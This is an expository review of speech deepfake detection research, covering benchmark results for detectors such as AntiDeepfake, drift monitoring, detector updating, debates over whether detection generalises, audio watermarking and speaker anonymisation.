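The ASVspoof organisers test detectors on fakes that researchers make for the purpose, whereas TrueMedia, a non-profit, collected fakes that were already circulating. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting dataset, which came from social media and users of a detection platform. It has 56.5 hours of audio as well as video and images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source audio detectors had a 48% lower AUC (the probability that a detector scores a random real clip above a random fake one) on this dataset than on earlier benchmarks.

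In his 2025 keynote, Yamagishi compared the EERs of three detectors on this audio:

| Detector | Zero-shot | With lookup of labelled examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 55.22% | not tested | 16.99% |
| P3 | 43.00% | not tested | 15.38% |
| AntiDeepfake | 27.76% | 14.78% | 12.52% |

AASIST is an older detector that works directly on the waveform, and P3 is an earlier NII detector built on a self-supervised speech model. In a zero-shot test, the detector has not been trained on any examples from the dataset. AASIST's 55.22% is slightly worse than guessing.

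In *Post-training for Deepfake Speech Detection*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) present AntiDeepfake. They took self-supervised models that had learned from natural speech and trained them further to tell real speech from speech with artefacts, using 74,000 hours of recordings, 56,000 of them genuine, in more than 100 languages. The resulting detector had about half the zero-shot error of AASIST, but it still misjudged more than a quarter of the clips.

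The fine-tuned results support Yamagishi's emphasis on updating. AASIST has about 300,000 parameters and this version of AntiDeepfake has about 2 billion, yet AASIST did better after fine-tuning on examples from the collection than AntiDeepfake did without them. Yamagishi warns that fine-tuning makes a detector overfit to one dataset, so the last column may overstate how well these detectors would do elsewhere. Even the best of them misclassified about one clip in eight, and Chandra and colleagues found that fine-tuned and commercial detectors were both less accurate than human forensic analysts.

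### Looking up labelled examples

The lookup method needs no further training. AntiDeepfake converts a clip into a list of numbers, and the system searches a database of clips labelled real or fake for those with the most similar numbers. It then uses their labels to classify the new clip. To cover a new generator, the defender adds examples of its output to the database.

Lookup gave AntiDeepfake about 85% of the improvement that fine-tuning did. Combining the two gave 12.86%, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. Yamagishi recommends lookup to avoid overfitting the model to one dataset.

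Xuechen Liu, Xin Wang and Yamagishi describe the method in a paper with "Zero-Day" in its title, but their labelled examples came from the training portion of Deepfake-Eval-2024 itself, so they probably resembled the test clips in source and method. The 14.78% therefore reflects performance soon after somebody has found and labelled similar fakes. The zero-shot figure of 27.76% is a better guide to performance before that. Lookup could shorten the zero-day attack period by removing the retraining step, but somebody still has to collect the examples.

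### Deciding when to update

Updating on a fixed schedule wastes effort if nothing has changed and leaves a gap if something has. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi (2025), in *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection*, tested whether a team could instead watch for drift, meaning that incoming fakes differ more and more from a fixed reference set. They recorded the internal values that a detector computes just before its final score. For each value, they compared its distribution across new fakes with its distribution across fakes from ASVspoof 2019, then added up the differences:

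drift = W(new₁, reference₁) + W(new₂, reference₂) + … + W(newₘ, referenceₘ)

Here m is the number of internal values, from 160 to 1,920 depending on the detector. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the values in one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other.

Across 54 text-to-speech systems from the past eight years, the newest tended to show the most drift. However, high drift does not prove that a detector is failing. In a smaller test with 12 systems, the largest detector made no errors, even though the newer systems still showed more drift. An alarm is therefore a reason to check the detector, which may not need an update.

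The researchers then fine-tuned the largest detector on different amounts of fake speech and tested it on the newest generators. Its EER before any update was 6.42%.

| Fakes used for the update | 0.5 hours | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the newest generators | 6.35% | 5.36% | 2.23% | 0.57% |
| From the next-newest group | 6.37% | 5.64% | 3.22% | 1.52% |
| From the oldest group | 6.38% | 6.39% | 5.92% | 3.99% |

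Eight hours of fakes is very little next to 74,000 hours of training data. The middle row is also encouraging, because the detector improved on generators that were not in the update. Wang, Ge and Yamagishi suggest that these generators share techniques with the ones in the update, such as diffusion, which builds up a signal by gradually removing noise.

Updating the detector with the oldest fakes also helped, although it did not reduce the drift of the newest ones. One possible reason is that each update also contained an equal amount of real speech from the same corpus as the real speech in the test, so the detector may have improved partly by adapting to those recordings. Unfamiliar real speech had caused many of the errors in ASVspoof 2021.

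This drift measure compares fakes with fakes, so the team must already know which incoming clips are fake. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that needs no such labels. It compares each recording with both the real and the fake speech in the detector's training data. If the recording resembles only one of them, the detector's verdict stands. If it resembles both or neither, the monitor sends it for review.

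Without the monitor, one detector accepted 61.72% of the fakes in In-the-Wild, the collection of celebrity clips. A badly placed threshold accounts for part of this, since the detector's EER there was 18.18%. With the monitor, the detectors accepted fewer than 1% of fakes without review in every test. But the monitor sent 58–91% of the In-the-Wild clips for review, depending on the detector. Even for detectors trained on ASVspoof 5, it flagged about 80% of the ASVspoof 5 test clips. A forensic laboratory might accept that, but a social network could not review most of its audio by hand.

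### Choosing new examples and keeping old ones

Yamagishi proposes active data selection for choosing what to add when a team updates a detector. The current detector scores a pool of candidate clips, and the team adds the clips with the least certain scores to the training set, fine-tunes the detector and repeats. In his Japanese talk, Yamagishi describes an experiment with Xin Wang that started from the 2019 training set and added about 2,560 clips per round, up to about 20,500. Errors gradually fell on all four test sets, and selection worked better than adding clips at random. The advantage may be modest. In the drift study, Wang, Ge and Yamagishi sampled at random because it took fewer resources and, they wrote, was only slightly worse.

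The choice of training examples can still matter a great deal. In *Not All Attacks Are Learned Equally in Speech Deepfake Detection*, Singh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) removed each possible pair of the four text-to-speech methods from the 2019 training set in turn. For a detector with self-supervised features, removing one pair raised the error from 0.56% to 17.81%, while removing any other pair left it between 0.52% and 1.52%. Leaving out the wrong generators would therefore raise the error by far more than the difference between active and random selection.

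Active selection also misses fakes that the detector classifies as real speech with high confidence, because it picks the clips with the lowest confidence. The team needs another way to find those fakes, such as fraud reports.

The update must not make the detector forget older attacks either. Gottardis, Tamiazzo and Milani (2026), in *Traceback Translators Against Forgetting in Continual Fake Speech Detection*, retrained a detector on one new dataset at a time, without the old data. Its error on the new data fell to between 0.28% and 3.27%, but its error on the older ASVspoof 2019 data rose from 9.74% to between 43% and 72%. They then froze the detector and trained a small add-on network to convert features of the new recordings into a form the old classifier could handle. The error on ASVspoof 2019 stayed at 9.74%, and the error on the new data was about 7–11%. Since the ASVspoof figure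 did not change, the old recordings probably bypassed the add-on, so a deployed system would have to work out which recordings need it.

A simpler approach is to keep some old data when updating a detector. Xiao and Vu (2026), in *What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?*, trained three detectors on fakes from 19 generators, one generator after another. Replaying a small stock of old examples during each update gave the most consistently low errors of the four strategies they tried. This supports Yamagishi's practice of keeping earlier attacks in the training set, but the ASVspoof 5 experiments with combined training sets showed that more old data can make a detector worse on other data.

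Besides finding new tools quickly, Yamagishi names a second unsolved problem, which is cutting the cost of collecting data and updating models so that teams can update more often. Lookup and small updates help with the cost but do little to help a team find new tools, which it must do before it can start an update. Teams can't rely on existing research datasets instead, because Yamagishi notes that deepfake voices on social media differ from those in all of them, including his own.

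### Whether detection can generalise

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) doubt that updates can ever keep up. In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, they argue that a detector must handle too many combinations of device, codec, language and generator. Ten devices, ten codecs, ten languages and a hundred generators give 100,000 combinations, and one more codec adds 10,000. They call the growing gap between these combinations and the available training data "coverage debt". Attackers can look for the uncovered combinations, so a good average score offers limited protection. They also argue that real and synthetic speech increasingly overlap as generators improve and phone lines and codecs distort both. More data cannot remove that overlap, so some errors will always remain.

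As evidence, they regrouped the results of Kwok and colleagues by the year in which each generator appeared. Errors were fairly low for generators from 2019 to 2022 and rose sharply for those from 2024, especially when the real speech came from meetings, interviews or social media. But the detector was fixed, so the rise shows that a detector goes out of date, as Yamagishi also says, but not how well a regularly updated one would have done.

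*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about hybrid attacks, in which an attacker chains several synthesis methods. These attacks can produce combinations of artefacts that no training set contains, and Hong and colleagues say that gradually adding data cannot solve this. They want detectors that learn properties common to all synthetic speech. They did not test hybrid attacks, but a detector they tested had an error of 0.83% on the three generators it had trained on and 24.84% on eight others.

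That test had only 326 clips, and three generators is a very narrow training set. The same detector, trained on Mandarin, had an error of only 4.59% on the English ASVspoof 2021 deepfake task, which includes more than 100 generation methods absent from its training data. So unfamiliar generators alone cannot explain the 24.84% error. Hong and colleagues found that many of the failures involved high-quality diffusion systems, whose speech has natural rhythm and breathing.

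The NII researchers whose view JStories reported are more optimistic about broad training. There is good evidence that it helps detectors catch unseen fakes, at least to some extent. AntiDeepfake's broader training improved its results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, and in the drift study, updating a detector on one group of generators helped it detect fakes from the next. This transfer also weakens the coverage argument, because defenders do not have to collect every combination. Hong and colleagues themselves cut their detector's error on noisy speech from 16.24% to 2.55% by adding artificial distortions to the training data.

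But transfer is unreliable. In two papers from autumn 2026, detectors still did much worse away from their training data:

- Prokeš and colleagues report errors of 0.13–4.36% on test data from the same benchmark as the training data, and 6.96–18.20% on other datasets.
- Singh and colleagues report that a standard detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an error of 0.56% on that test, 25.43% on ASVspoof 5 and 42.07% on Fake-or-Real, another collection of real and synthetic speech.

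These detectors had much narrower training than AntiDeepfake, so their results do not show that broad training fails. AntiDeepfake's 27.76% on circulating fakes is stronger evidence that broad training is not enough yet.

Researchers close to Yamagishi are also cautious. In a 2026 lecture, *Progress of Speech Generative AI and Countermeasures against Speech Deepfake*, Xin Wang concluded that "generalization remains unsolved". In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2025), King calls fakes from a completely new kind of generator a fundamental problem. King, a professor at Edinburgh, worked with Yamagishi on synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

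Yamagishi disagrees less in practice with Berisha and colleagues than the titles suggest. Berisha and colleagues would use detectors to flag suspicious recordings and add other checks before any high-stakes decision. Yamagishi also wants other defences, though he expects more from regular detector updates than they do.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated audio to identify its origin later. In recent systems, one neural network adds a faint signal that encodes a short message, such as the generator's name, and a second network recovers the message. Developers train the two together so that listeners cannot hear the signal but the second network can still decode it after the audio has been distorted.

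Yamagishi points out that only a company's own decoder can read its watermark, so the company can show that somebody misused its product but cannot identify speech from every generator. An attacker can also choose a generator that adds no watermark. In Yamagishi's diagram of the defences, such fakes go to an ordinary detector.

In 2025, Yamagishi judged watermarking to be about as accurate as detection, but its accuracy varies sharply with conditions. Wang cites a comparison he co-authored with Yamagishi, in which watermark detection had an error near 0% on untransmitted audio but above 50% after one audio codec. Wang also cites tests showing that watermarks can be removed by neural codecs, speech enhancement and voice conversion, even when the conversion target is the same speaker's voice. He lists the robustness of watermarks as another unsolved problem.

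*FakeMark* (2025), by Ge, Wang and Yamagishi, combines watermarking with source tracing, which identifies the generator from its artefacts. The watermark is correlated with those artefacts, which may still identify the generator if an attacker removes the watermark. The researchers report that this worked better than either approach alone on various datasets and under distortion. But they tested only generator architectures that the system had seen in training, so they have not shown that it can trace an unknown tool. They also found that stronger watermarks survive distortion better but degrade the speech more.

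A watermark can also protect genuine recordings. In another design from Yamagishi's group, a publisher embeds the speaker's voice vector in a recording. If somebody later converts the voice, it no longer matches the vector, and the mismatch reveals the change.

Yamagishi's diagram also includes C2PA, an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin and edits. Broadcasters could use such records to show where their material came from, regardless of which generators attackers use. A missing record proves little, because much genuine audio, including ordinary phone calls, has none.

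### Speaker anonymisation

Speaker anonymisation acts earlier than the other defences, before an attacker has a voice to clone. Before posting a recording, someone alters it so that the words remain usable but listeners and software cannot identify the speaker. In a method from Yamagishi's group, software separates the speech into intonation, speech sounds and a speaker vector. It replaces that vector with an average of several other people's vectors and generates the speech again, so a cloning tool can copy only the artificial voice.

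Yamagishi helped run the VoicePrivacy Challenges of 2020 and 2022, which tested such systems against attackers of different strengths. The systems gave some protection at every level, but the speech became less useful as the organisers required more privacy. His group found a similar loss of usefulness when it anonymised an entire speech database. A speaker recognition model trained on the altered copy had an error of 7.3%, against 1.3% for one trained on the original. Yamagishi therefore recommends different methods for casual and high-security uses.

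Later work suggests that the privacy tests were too easy. In a 2025 study that Wang cites, Tomashenko, Vincent and Tommasi identified speakers from the lengths of their speech sounds, even after one of the best systems from the 2022 challenge had disguised their voices. Accent and choice of words can also reveal who is speaking. These traits are more useful for identifying someone than for cloning their voice, so the method may still prevent cloning even when it fails to hide the speaker's identity.

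Anonymisation also creates a problem for detectors because it uses voice conversion. Under the ASVspoof 5 definition, an anonymised recording counts as spoofed speech even if the speaker said every word and isn't impersonating anyone.
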